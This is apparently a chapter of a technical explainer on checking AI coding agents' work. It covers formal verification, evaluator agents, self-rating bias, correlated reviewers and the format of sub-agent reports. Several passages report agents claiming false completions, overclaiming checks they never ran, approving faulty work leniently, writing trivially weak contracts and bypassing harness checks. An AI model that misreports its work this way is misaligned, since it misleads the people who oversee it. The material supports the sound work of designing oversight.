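The tests described so far try a limited number of cases. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds in every case. The usual method gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that will be true when it finishes. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code always fulfils its contract. Writing good contracts for a large program has traditionally taken experts months.

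*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns one agent to each function of a C program. Each agent writes its function's contract and submits it to Frama-C/WP, an established verifier. The verifier contains no language model that the agent could persuade to accept a contract, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's word.

The agents don't wait for each other. If an agent's function calls another that has no contract yet, the agent assumes one and continues. Once the real contract is available, the agent rechecks its proof. If the contract is too weak for the proof, the agent can ask the other function's agent for a stronger one, which that agent accepts only if it can prove it. Ordinary scheduling software passes these requests along. Assumptions about another agent's work are therefore checked by proof, whereas an agent in CooperBench had to trust its partner's promise.

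The largest program tested had 20,423 lines and reads X.509 certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. The goal was to rule out runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or reading memory that the program doesn't own. The researchers compared VERDICT with two earlier tools, PREGUSS and SpecSyn, and ran all three with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Average of three runs | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract goals proved | Minutes |
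|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 |

Under six hours is remarkably fast for a program of this size, but the proof is incomplete. Lin and colleagues' guarantee covers a group of functions only when the agents have proved everything they set out to prove about those functions, and here they left almost a tenth of the contract goals unproved. The researchers claim to have ruled out nearly all potential runtime errors. VERDICT can't yet handle programs that need proofs about structures such as linked lists and trees.

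More generally, the agents write the contracts that they then prove, so a contract can be too weak. A function that should reverse a list can have the postcondition "true", which any code fulfils. VERDICT partly guards against this, because an agent whose own function needs the list reversed will ask for a stronger contract. When the researchers switched off such requests, the share of contract goals proved in two smaller parts of the certificate program fell from 99.7% to 81%. But an agent asks only for what its own proof requires, so no agent will request stronger contracts for the top-level functions, which no other function in the program calls.

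The runtime-error goals are harder for an agent to weaken, since software generates them from the code. But the guarantee holds only if whoever calls the top functions meets their preconditions. If an agent made a proof easier by requiring a well-formed certificate, the proof wouldn't cover a malformed one from an attacker, which is the case that matters. A person should read the contracts of the top functions, which are far fewer than the lines of code.

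Even a complete proof that the program never crashes wouldn't show that it makes the right decision about a certificate. Proving that requires a contract about the decision, and the contract can be wrong. For the refund function, let *P* be what the customer paid, *R* the sum of earlier refunds and *x* the new refund. The faulty code guarantees that *x* ≤ *P*, and a verifier could prove this for every possible amount. The shop needs *R* + *x* ≤ *P*. With a payment of €100 and two refunds of €60, both refunds meet the first condition, but the second refund violates the shop's condition because 60 + 60 is more than 100. A worker that wasn't told about separate returns could easily write the first condition as its contract and prove it.

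## Using a second agent as reviewer

A test suite or a proof can be sound and still miss the refund flaw, because it checks only the conditions that someone wrote down. A second agent can also read the developer's original request, open the finished program and try things that no test covers. But this reviewer is also a language model, so its approval is one more claim by a model. That claim is stronger evidence when the reviewer is strict and tends not to make the same mistakes as the worker.

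### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by Prithvi Rajasekaran of a system in which one agent builds a web application and another looks for faults in it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* describes him as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. He had noticed that agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

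The system has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves most technical details open because a mistake there would carry through to later work. In the main test, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. The planner expanded this into 16 features spread over ten sprints, short stretches of work with a check at the end.

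Before each sprint, the generator (the worker) and the evaluator agree on what "done" means. The generator proposes in a file what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator responds, and they continue until they agree. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe the evaluator objecting to weak tests, missing edge cases and excessive scope at this stage. The agreement for the third sprint, on the level editor, had 27 criteria.

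The generator then builds the feature, checks its own work and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server and checks the contents of the database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the whole sprint fails, so good visual design can't make up for broken functionality. The generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong and tries again.

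The evaluator found faults that ordinary tests had missed. Prabaker and Wilson describe one in which the server matched incoming addresses in the wrong order, which could have broken the live application even though the unit tests (tests of individual functions) passed.

For comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its game maker looked plausible at first, but in play mode the characters appeared and didn't respond to the keyboard. The three agents' version had some minor flaws, but he could play the game.

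### Making the evaluator strict

The first evaluator was too lenient, although its comments made it seem critical. Rajasekaran watched it find real faults, decide they weren't a big deal and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler faults.

To correct this, he read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with, and changed its instructions to cover those cases. It took several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. For a related evaluator that judged only web page design, he also supplied examples with detailed scores. In both cases the strictness came from a person, who reviewed the evaluator's decisions as well as the application. He still found this far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

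The shop's developer could tune an evaluator in the same way. Suppose the developer reads in the log that the evaluator made one refund, saw the correct amount and approved the function. The developer could add an instruction to repeat any action that moves money and check the total afterwards. That instruction would expose the refund flaw and also apply to vouchers and store credit.

If the developer tunes the evaluator by correcting only its lenient decisions, the evaluator may start to reject sound work, and the generator will waste time on unnecessary repairs. Comparing the evaluator's decisions with a person's can reveal both kinds of error, but Rajasekaran doesn't report how often it wrongly accepted or rejected work, so his account doesn't show how accurate it became.

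The evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. When he played the game, his character sank into a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked his way.

### What the evaluator cost and where it helped

The three agents took about six hours to build the game maker and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

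The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The planner's specification went well beyond what the single agent attempted, and the agreed criteria gave the generator a clearer target. In the web design experiment, both agents received the grading criteria, and the pages were noticeably better in the first round, before the evaluator gave any feedback. Telling a worker how its work will be graded costs little, so a developer might try that before paying for an evaluator.

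It is also one author's comparison, and he judged his own system's results. Prabaker and Wilson describe the same experiments from inside the same company, so their talk doesn't independently confirm the findings.

A later version of the system gave a more qualified result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran began removing parts of the system one at a time. The new model could build for over two hours without sprints, so he dropped them and had the evaluator examine the application only after the build. He then requested a browser-based music production program, which took about four hours and $124. The evaluator caught two false completions in the generator's work. It first reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and, after the generator had made repairs, that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

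However, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably. It still helped with tasks at the limit of the model's ability. That limit has probably moved again since Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A developer could find it by running the evaluator on a sample of jobs and counting the serious faults that the worker and the tests missed. Whether the orchestrator should be able to skip the evaluator is a separate question.

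The evaluator of the music program also had a limit that better instructions couldn't remove. It could operate every control but couldn't hear the result, and according to Prabaker and Wilson, the music was poor.

### Why a separate agent may be stricter

Rajasekaran's explanation is that a model is more critical of work it didn't produce in the same session. Several experiments support part of this.

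In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this bias on code. Models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how correct the patches were. Sometimes a model gave its rating in the same reply or the next turn. Other times the researchers put the patch in a user's message in a new conversation. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

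The score was 0.99 when the model rated its patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. The drop came mainly from the model rating its bad patches too generously. In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own earlier work.

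Simply telling a model that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. On coding tasks, the leniency also mostly disappeared when the patch in the conversation came from another model. So removing the author's name would do little, but moving the patch to a fresh context helps and takes almost no effort. The 0.99 is probably too high for everyday code review, since the conversations were short and correctness was judged by a benchmark's tests.

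Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, isolated the effect more precisely. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they presented the same statement as a user's message, a tool's result or a memory entry. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, usually with 30 problems each. In ten of them, the model explicitly rejected the statement significantly more often when it was labeled as coming from outside, by 23 to 93 percentage points with the most effective label.

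The experiment also tested whether telling a model to doubt itself has the same effect. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on arithmetic:

| What the model received | Share of false statements it explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| The statement in its own reasoning, with a request to audit | 16.7% |
| A warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors | 3.3% |
| A warning that its arithmetic might be wrong | 0% |
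| An instruction to restate its intermediate results and verify them | 23.3% |
| The same statement in a memory block, with the original request to audit | 70.0% |

The model could still do the sums despite the warnings. It often recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the false statement, and the external labels made little difference to its final answers. But naming the fault matters for a reviewer, because the worker can't repair something that nobody has pointed out. Chen and colleagues think an external message gives the model a distinct claim to reject. This may also partly explain why FaithDetector, which checks a report claim by claim, did better than a single general request.

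The effect may be smaller in current models. Chen and colleagues used older ones, chose problems on which the models had failed to correct themselves, and didn't test code. Models that already rejected most false statements had little room to improve. An external label also doesn't guarantee skepticism. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory block as true and not verify it, the share of false statements it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%. An orchestrator that presents a worker's report to the evaluator as established fact might undo the benefit of using a separate agent.

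A fresh context also doesn't make a model better at finding faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own code and writing, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

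Song first reported a significant advantage over the single review. The advantage disappeared after he excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The records of the remaining reviews are also unverified.

The two results are compatible if a fresh context mainly removes leniency. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a patch, which leniency directly affects. Song's reviewers had to find particular errors, and they found only 27% of them even in a fresh session. UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* also describe a new context as "not automatically smarter".

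### Confident endings and missing evidence

An evaluator in a fresh context can still go wrong if most of its evidence comes from the worker. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that reported success when the system's state showed they had failed. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. Advani asked five models to read complete transcripts of customer-service jobs and decide whether the agent had finished the task.

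The judges did little better than guessing, and no combination of model and instructions reached an AUROC above 0.65, even when Advani gave them a checklist or the full specification that defined success. The agent's wording explains much of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored transcripts with phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completeness than those in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened.

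Removing the agent's final message slightly helped four of the five judges. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.576 to 0.640. This gives some support to withholding a worker's report until the evaluator has inspected the work. But the judges also failed on a second set of tasks, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions and no closing message. On these tasks, they tended to take a long, complicated list as a sign of success, even when the agent had read a lot of data and changed nothing.

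A much simpler program did better. Advani trained it on transcripts with known outcomes to recognize words and word pairs that often accompany false success. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false, and its accuracy dropped when Advani trained it on airline jobs and tested it on retail jobs, or the reverse. It could help a developer decide which reports to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to reject work on its own.

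These results probably understate how well current evaluators judge code. The tasks involved customer service and personal apps, and Advani's judges are older models. FaithDetector, which uses a newer model, caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding reports.

The more lasting problem is that Advani's judges could only read, so none of them could check the airline's database for the refund. Anthropic's evaluator, by contrast, could press the recording button and see that nothing happened. Advani recommends checking claims against the system's state when the stakes are high. An evaluator that only reads a worker's account of a test run is in much the same position as the orchestrator, however strict its instructions.

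### What a second reviewer adds

If one evaluator misses faults, adding another seems the obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults.

Suppose workers submit 100 changes and 30 are faulty. The first reviewer misses 20% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It therefore accepts 6 faulty changes and 63 sound ones, so 8.7% of the 69 accepted changes are faulty. A second reviewer then checks those 69, and only the ones it also accepts go through.

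| Who reviews | Faulty changes accepted | Sound changes accepted | Share of accepted work that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One reviewer | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |
| A second, independent reviewer with the same rates | 1.2 | 56.7 | 2.1% |
| A second reviewer that misses 80% of what the first missed | 4.8 | 56.7 | 7.8% |

In general, let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *m* the share of faults that the first reviewer misses and *r* the share of sound work that each reviewer rejects. Let *c* be the share of the first reviewer's missed faults that the second also misses. If the two reject sound work independently, the faulty share of what both accept is

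*f·m·c* / (*f·m·c* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)²)

For independent reviewers with the same rates, *c* equals *m*, which is 0.2 here. If the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first, *c* is closer to 1, and the developer learns very little from a second approval.

The second reviewer in the last row rejects 6.3 sound changes, as many as the independent reviewer, but catches only 1.2 faulty ones. The worker would receive about five mistaken rejections for each correct one.

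To decide whether a second agent is worth using, UT Austin suggests multiplying the chance that it finds something new by the cost of missing it, and comparing the result with the cost of the review. If a missed fault costs €200, the independent reviewer saves about €14 per change, because it finds a fault in 7% of the changes it reads. The reviewer that shares the first agent's mistakes saves about €3.50. The cost of repairing sound work still has to be subtracted from both figures.

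Reviewers can make the same mistake because they received the same misleading conversation, lack the same evidence or run on similar models. A fresh context addresses only the first cause. In the refund job, a reviewer that receives only the worker's assignment and the diff has no information about separate returns. A second reviewer with the same material lacks that information too, even if another company trained its model. Giving one of them the developer's full conversation and letting it make two refunds in the running shop would probably help more than changing the model.

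### Different models and shared mistakes

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on using a different model, with the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors. Adding a second fresh review by the same model brought the total to 64, and adding one by GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85. The rate used in the worked example, the share of errors missed by the first review that the second also missed, was 91% for Claude and 69% for GPT-5.4.

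GPT-5.4 was also a good reviewer on its own, finding 64 errors, so its advantage may not come entirely from being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one review by each model, and the remaining difference could be chance. The 85 also comes from one of the most favourable pairings of the available reviews. The program that matched findings to errors may have undercounted Claude's findings, because many were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

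Even so, the two models missed many of the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed. Both reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors. On the code samples alone, a fresh Claude session had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), so a different model isn't necessarily the better code reviewer.

Larger groups have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models on a labelling task. A group of *k* correlated judges is equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten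 judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families reduced the shared errors but did not eliminate them.

Neither study was about code review, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. If two reviewers' misses correlated at 0.39 in the worked example, the second would miss about half of what the first missed, and about 5% of accepted work would be faulty. That is lower than the 8.7% with one reviewer, but well above the 2.1% expected if the reviewers' misses were independent.

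Another reason to use a different model is that models tend to favour work from their own family, or developer's line of models. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. In all four families tested, support for those answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from judges in the same family than from other judges. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

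The evidence from other models is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same tendency in older versions of Claude and GPT, but not in older versions of Llama or Mistral. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical answers, hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of each judge's preference for its own work.

These studies mostly asked judges to compare or score answers, but a code reviewer usually has to accept or reject a single change, so the percentages don't carry over directly. When an orchestrator asks an evaluator to choose between two workers' versions, the order in which they are shown may matter more than the model family. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, and the judge picked a different winner the second time in 55.4% of cases. Running the comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a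 tie prevents the order from deciding the result.

Whichever model does the reviewing, it may report checks that it never made. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to detect one kind of false claim. Software records which files reached the agent's context window, and a judge compares that list with the files the agent claims to have read in full. A harness could do the same for an evaluator by recording the pages it opened, the buttons it pressed and the commit it tested. If the evaluator approves the refund function and the record shows only one refund, the developer knows the evaluator never tested for the flaw.

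## What a sub-agent sends back to the orchestrator

The harness may hold a full record of a worker's job, but the orchestrator usually receives only a short message. Sub-agents are used partly to keep searches, test logs and failed attempts out of the orchestrator's context window, but that material is also the evidence for whether the message is true. In the refund job, the test worker reported only how many tests passed, while its record would have shown that all six tests made single refunds.

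### The case for short returns

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that sub-agents should send back short results. Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, was restructuring part of a program with Claude Code and four sub-agents. Results were arriving out of order, and the session had become harder to follow than the code. He stopped and asked the orchestrator to criticize its decision to delegate.

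The orchestrator suggested checking on the running agents, and when Garg agreed, its tool copied a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main conversation. A second status check did the same. The orchestrator later identified these copies as the largest use of tokens, though Garg had expected that to be the workers' repeated reading of the same files. He had no token counts for each call, so he treats this as the orchestrator's account and not as a measurement.

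His objection to the transcripts has two parts. They stay in the orchestrator's context after they have served their purpose, so every later turn carries them along. They also compete for the model's attention, which makes it harder to pick out what matters even when the window has plenty of room left. Garg therefore sees sub-agents mainly as a way to protect the orchestrator's working memory, with speed as a by-product. He added four rules to the instructions that Claude Code loads in every session:

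- Start two to four agents at a time. Before starting five or more, ask whether tasks that share files or conventions should be merged.
- Don't poll running agents when the answer is already known, and don't fetch a full transcript to answer a lightweight question.
- Don't let agents that run at the same time use Git commands that affect the whole repository. (One worker had temporarily set aside uncommitted changes while others were writing in the same folder, though nothing broke.)
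- When two tasks need the same files, combine them instead of adding agents.

Garg still doesn't know how to measure these downsides without relying on the orchestrator's account of its own mistakes. He also doesn't know when adding another instruction creates too much process, or which mistakes he is still missing. He calibrated the numbers on his own work with Claude Sonnet 5 and doesn't present them as general limits.

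The essay doesn't discuss how an orchestrator should check a worker's claims. Whether the refund function works isn't a lightweight question, so the second rule would allow the orchestrator to fetch the transcript. But if the only alternative to a worker's summary is a transcript of tens of thousands of tokens, an orchestrator with that rule will probably settle for the summary.

### What a crowded context does

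Anchan and Sen (2026) provide some evidence for Garg's point about attention in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a ledger's running balance while all earlier transactions accumulated in its context. The model got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held between 36,000 and 45,000.

Each step in that task depended on earlier ones, so length was not the only difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 4% to 6% even with 63,000 tokens of context. But as the prompts grew longer, the model more often failed to put its answer on a separate line, as the instructions at the top required. This failure rate rose from 0% on the shortest prompts to 25.5% on the longest. An orchestrator full of transcripts might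 similarly keep reading code competently but fail to follow an early instruction to verify work before accepting it. Current orchestrators run on much stronger models, so the effect probably starts at far greater lengths.

In the ledger task, handing over with short notes worked better than one continuous session. When a fresh copy of the model took over from a note after every five transactions, the final balance was right in 64 of 100 ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49 for the single session. With 100 transactions per ledger, the results were 10 and 0. The researchers specified what each note had to contain, including the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Longer notes seemed to lose less information, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

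### Four forms of return

| Form of return | Cost in the orchestrator's context | What the orchestrator can check | What an omission can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare status, such as "done" | A few tokens | Almost nothing | Nearly everything about the work |
| Prose summary | A few hundred tokens | Whether the account is consistent and fits the assignment | Skipped tests, failed checks, the version tested |
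| Summary with references to evidence | A few hundred tokens, plus whatever the orchestrator looks up | Each claim that has a reference | Evidence the worker didn't cite, and requirements it never considered |
| Full trajectory | Often tens of thousands of tokens | Everything the harness recorded | Little that happened, though a reader can overlook it, and requirements nobody considered |

The difference in cost between full trajectories and summaries grows during a session because each call to the model normally includes the whole conversation so far. If three workers return their results and the orchestrator then makes 30 more calls, trajectories of 40,000 tokens each add 3.6 million tokens of input, while summaries of 500 tokens each add 45,000. If each summary is 700 tokens long with its references, and the orchestrator immediately looks up 1,000 tokens of evidence for each worker, the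 total is 153,000. Providers often charge less for repeated input, but the model still has to find the relevant parts of all that text.

A status alone mainly helps the harness decide whether to restart a worker. In *Mosaic* (2026), a system for training search agents, the orchestrator receives a combined message that marks each sub-agent "success" or "failed" and includes its findings. The label describes how the sub-agent's session ended, so a sub-agent marked "success" can still be wrong.

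A prose summary gives the orchestrator claims but no way to test them. As *SearchSwarm* (2026) points out for research agents, an orchestrator that can't see a sub-agent's work and receives no sources can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. Leaving out the supporting evidence can also make the answer worse. In *What Should Agents Say?* (2026), Huang, Wu and Zhang split the documents needed to answer a question between two agents. The agents scored 69.9 out of 100 when they exchanged results together with their actions and evidence, compared with 64.3 when they exchanged results alone. Sending only results also raised total token use by 12.9%, even though the messages were shorter. The test used a small model answering general questions, so the size of the effect may differ in coding.

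Better instructions can improve a summary. *DENSE* (2026) requires a summary of an agent's work to leave failed attempts out of the main account and list them separately as dead ends. The summary must also keep every check that supports the result, and it may record an important value only if a later action verified it. A worker could follow the same rules when it reports to an orchestrator.

Only the full trajectory includes what the worker did but didn't report, but it is expensive to pass on. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), when a more expensive GPT model took over another agent's coding job, each of its steps cost 1.6 times as much with the raw trajectory as with a summary. However, someone other than the orchestrator can read the trajectory. *HANSEL* (2026) describes software that picks out the pages and passages behind a web agent's answer from its full log, so that a person can check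 them without relying on the agent to select the evidence.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining a short account with stored records. The paper's coding agent keeps a compact list of facts, guesses and open tasks in its context. Software stores every action and its result separately, and the list's entries point to those records. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 86.9% and used about 209,000 tokens per task. An agent that kept its full history in context solved 68.0% and used 1.7 million tokens per task.

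In a second comparison, one version of the software recovered only records linked to the agent's current facts, guesses and unfinished tasks. The full version could also recover evidence for completed work when a failure put an earlier conclusion in doubt, which raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9% with almost the same number of tokens. These older records came from an average of 18 steps earlier. An orchestrator may likewise need a worker's evidence long after accepting its report, so the references should remain usable. However, this experiment involved a single agent looking up its own records and did not test whether false reports could be detected.

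### HTN-Orchestrate and unresolved results

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose returns include a summary, references to evidence, and a statement of whether the question is settled. A planner divides the task and gives each part to an orchestrator, which sends workers to investigate and verify.

Each investigating worker submits a report in a fixed format. The worker marks every condition that the answer must meet as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and gives its sources or calculations, its confidence and any conflicts it found. The orchestrator condenses these reports into a summary for the planner. The summary includes a reference to the full result and an outcome, either "resolved" or "exhausted_unresolved", which means that the orchestrator ran out of useful ways to continue while a decisive fact was still missing. Summaries of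 up to 6,000 characters then go to the parts of the task that depend on them.

The two outcomes are separate because a simple "done" could mean either that a worker has stopped or that it has enough evidence. Later work can then build on partial findings while the question stays marked as open. If the whole task remains unresolved, the planner can make one new plan using the facts found so far, each with an exact quotation and its source. In one example, the system had to find the third song on a blog's 24-song list. Its first search failed to find the post, but it kept its partial findings, made a new plan and found the song. A version that couldn't make a new plan wrongly answered "Silent Night".

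HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.73% of the questions in a web research benchmark correctly, compared with 87.28% for a system that used the same underlying model with one orchestrator and parallel sub-agents. On a physics research benchmark, it scored 46.00 out of 100, compared with 35.81. The researchers didn't test the system without its evidence references or unresolved outcomes, so these results don't show how much either contributed. The closest test removed the ability to make a new plan, which lowered accuracy on 200 web research questions from 92.0% to 89.5%, a difference of five questions that could easily be chance. None of the benchmarks involved writing software for a repository.

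### A sample return message

Suppose the shop's developer has discovered the refund flaw, and the orchestrator assigns a worker to fix it. A good return message might look like this:

```
TASK      Keep total refunds on an order within the amount paid
OUTCOME   Unresolved: 3 of 4 requirements checked
VERSION   Commit 4c1e9a7, branch refund-limit, no unsaved changes

R1  Refuse a refund larger than what remains after earlier refunds
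    Command: pytest tests/test_refunds.py -k second_refund
    Result:  2 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
    Output:  run-118

R2  Accept several partial refunds up to the full amount
    Command: pytest tests/test_refunds.py -k partial
    Result:  3 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
    Output:  run-119

R3  Keep existing features working
    Command: pytest tests
    Result:  412 passed, 0 failed, 1 skipped (the R4 test)
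    Output:  run-120

R4  Refuse the second of two €60 refunds sent at the same moment
    NOT CHECKED: needs a live database
    To check: pytest tests/test_refund_race.py --live-db

ALSO NOT CHECKED  Orders paid partly with a voucher
DEAD END          Checking the limit only in the refund form (run-114)
```

Pytest is a common program for running Python tests. Each run number refers to output the harness has stored. The message takes a few hundred tokens, while the output from all 413 tests stays outside the orchestrator's context.

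Listing the requirements separately also makes a missing one easier to notice. *AI Agent Development Workflow from Brief to Pull Request* (Conroy-Jones, 2026) uses a similar list, a coverage matrix, that links each requirement to its evidence. The orchestrator should compare such a list with the developer's own words, since the assignment it gave the sub-agent may already omit a requirement.

### Checking one line

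To verify R1, the orchestrator requests only the record for run-118 from the harness. The record contains the command, the commit, the time and the complete output. The orchestrator first checks that the command and result match the message, then compares the commit with the latest one on the branch.

Next, the orchestrator opens the two tests that ran. One should pay €100, refund €60, attempt another €60 refund and check that the shop refuses it. If the test instead attempts a single refund of €120, the output is genuine but doesn't support R1. If doubts remain, the orchestrator can have the harness rerun the command on the same commit. A developer can follow the same steps in a few minutes without opening the rest of the worker's record, and can choose the line at random so that the worker can't predict which claim will be checked.

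Software can do part of this. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), every claim must cite a specific piece of evidence, such as a recorded event, a tool call or a spreadsheet cell. The software rejects claims with missing or unsuitable references before checking whether they are true. It can compare expected and stored values directly, but it sends claims that need interpretation to a separate checker. For R1, software can compare the commits and the test counts, but someone has to read the tests to decide whether they really cover earlier refunds. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that their own links let a reader trace a conclusion to its evidence but do not establish that the conclusion follows from it.

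### Why the harness should capture the evidence

A reference to the harness's record of the test output is stronger evidence than a copy pasted into the worker's message. The harness records exactly what the command printed, but a model that retypes the output can cut it short or take it from the wrong version, as happened in some of Yang and colleagues' cases.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence, which a program can check against something outside the agent, from soft evidence, which is only as reliable as the model's text. It proposes that a harness accept finished work only after verifying hard evidence for every requirement. The sample message would fail this rule because R4 has no evidence. The harness could also fill in the command, version and result for each requirement itself. The worker would then only have to write which run supports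 which requirement, what it left unchecked and what it tried without success.

The harness should store these records where the worker can't change them. Conroy-Jones includes SHA-256 hashes in the final report. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file will almost certainly change the code. This helps reveal tampering if the worker can't change the recorded hash either, but it doesn't show that the original file was accurate.

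Even a protected record has no result for a check that nobody ran, and references to records are useless once the records are gone. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, so a team that wants to investigate a refund problem months later should save the relevant output with the pull request.

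## Making the orchestrator doubt its workers

Even when a worker's message includes a reference for every claim, the orchestrator can merge the work without looking any of them up. To prevent this, the developer can tell the orchestrator to be skeptical, the model's maker can train it to be, or the harness can block the work until a check passes. Instructions are easy to add but unreliable, and there is hardly any published evidence on training. Harness checks have the best results so far, although an orchestrator bypassed them in one experiment.

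### Telling it to be skeptical

The shop's developer could add a line to the project's standing instructions, such as "Verify every worker's claim before you merge." This would probably make the orchestrator check more. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) cites a finding that prompts asking for certainty make coding agents verify more.

More checking doesn't necessarily change what the orchestrator accepts. When Chen and colleagues warned a model that its earlier reasoning might contain errors, it did not reject more false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 planned to spot-check a sub-agent's findings, then checked the wrong ones and passed on a guess as a fact. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that orchestrators in a security benchmark still acted on a sub-agent's risky response in an average of 72.0% of the cases where another sub-agent had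 contradicted it. There may not yet be a comparable figure for ordinary coding mistakes.

The company Quesma ran an experiment in which four Claude models worked together in Claude Code, under instructions that left verification optional. Fable 5 was the orchestrator and was told not to edit files itself. Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 verified it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The system made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as compiling a project or recovering a password. It solved 78% of them.

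The orchestrator called the verifier in 76% of runs. Those runs succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. The author blames the missed calls on the instructions, which described the verifier's role but never required the orchestrator to use it.

The gap probably overstates what verification contributed. As the author acknowledges, the orchestrator called the verifier only when it considered the work finished, so the verified runs were already more promising. The failures also include 15 attempts at three security tasks, which a safety classifier refused whenever the orchestrator delegated them. If none of those attempts reached the verifier, they make up about a quarter of the failures among unverified runs, and the remaining unverified runs succeeded about half the time.

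Quesma concludes that mandatory verification would have put first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, then 83.8%, within reach. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing it would require rerunning the same tasks with the verifier compulsory, or choosing at random which runs to verify. This was also one company's test of one configuration. The finding that the orchestrator used its available verifier in only 76% of runs is firmer, because the experiment measured it directly.

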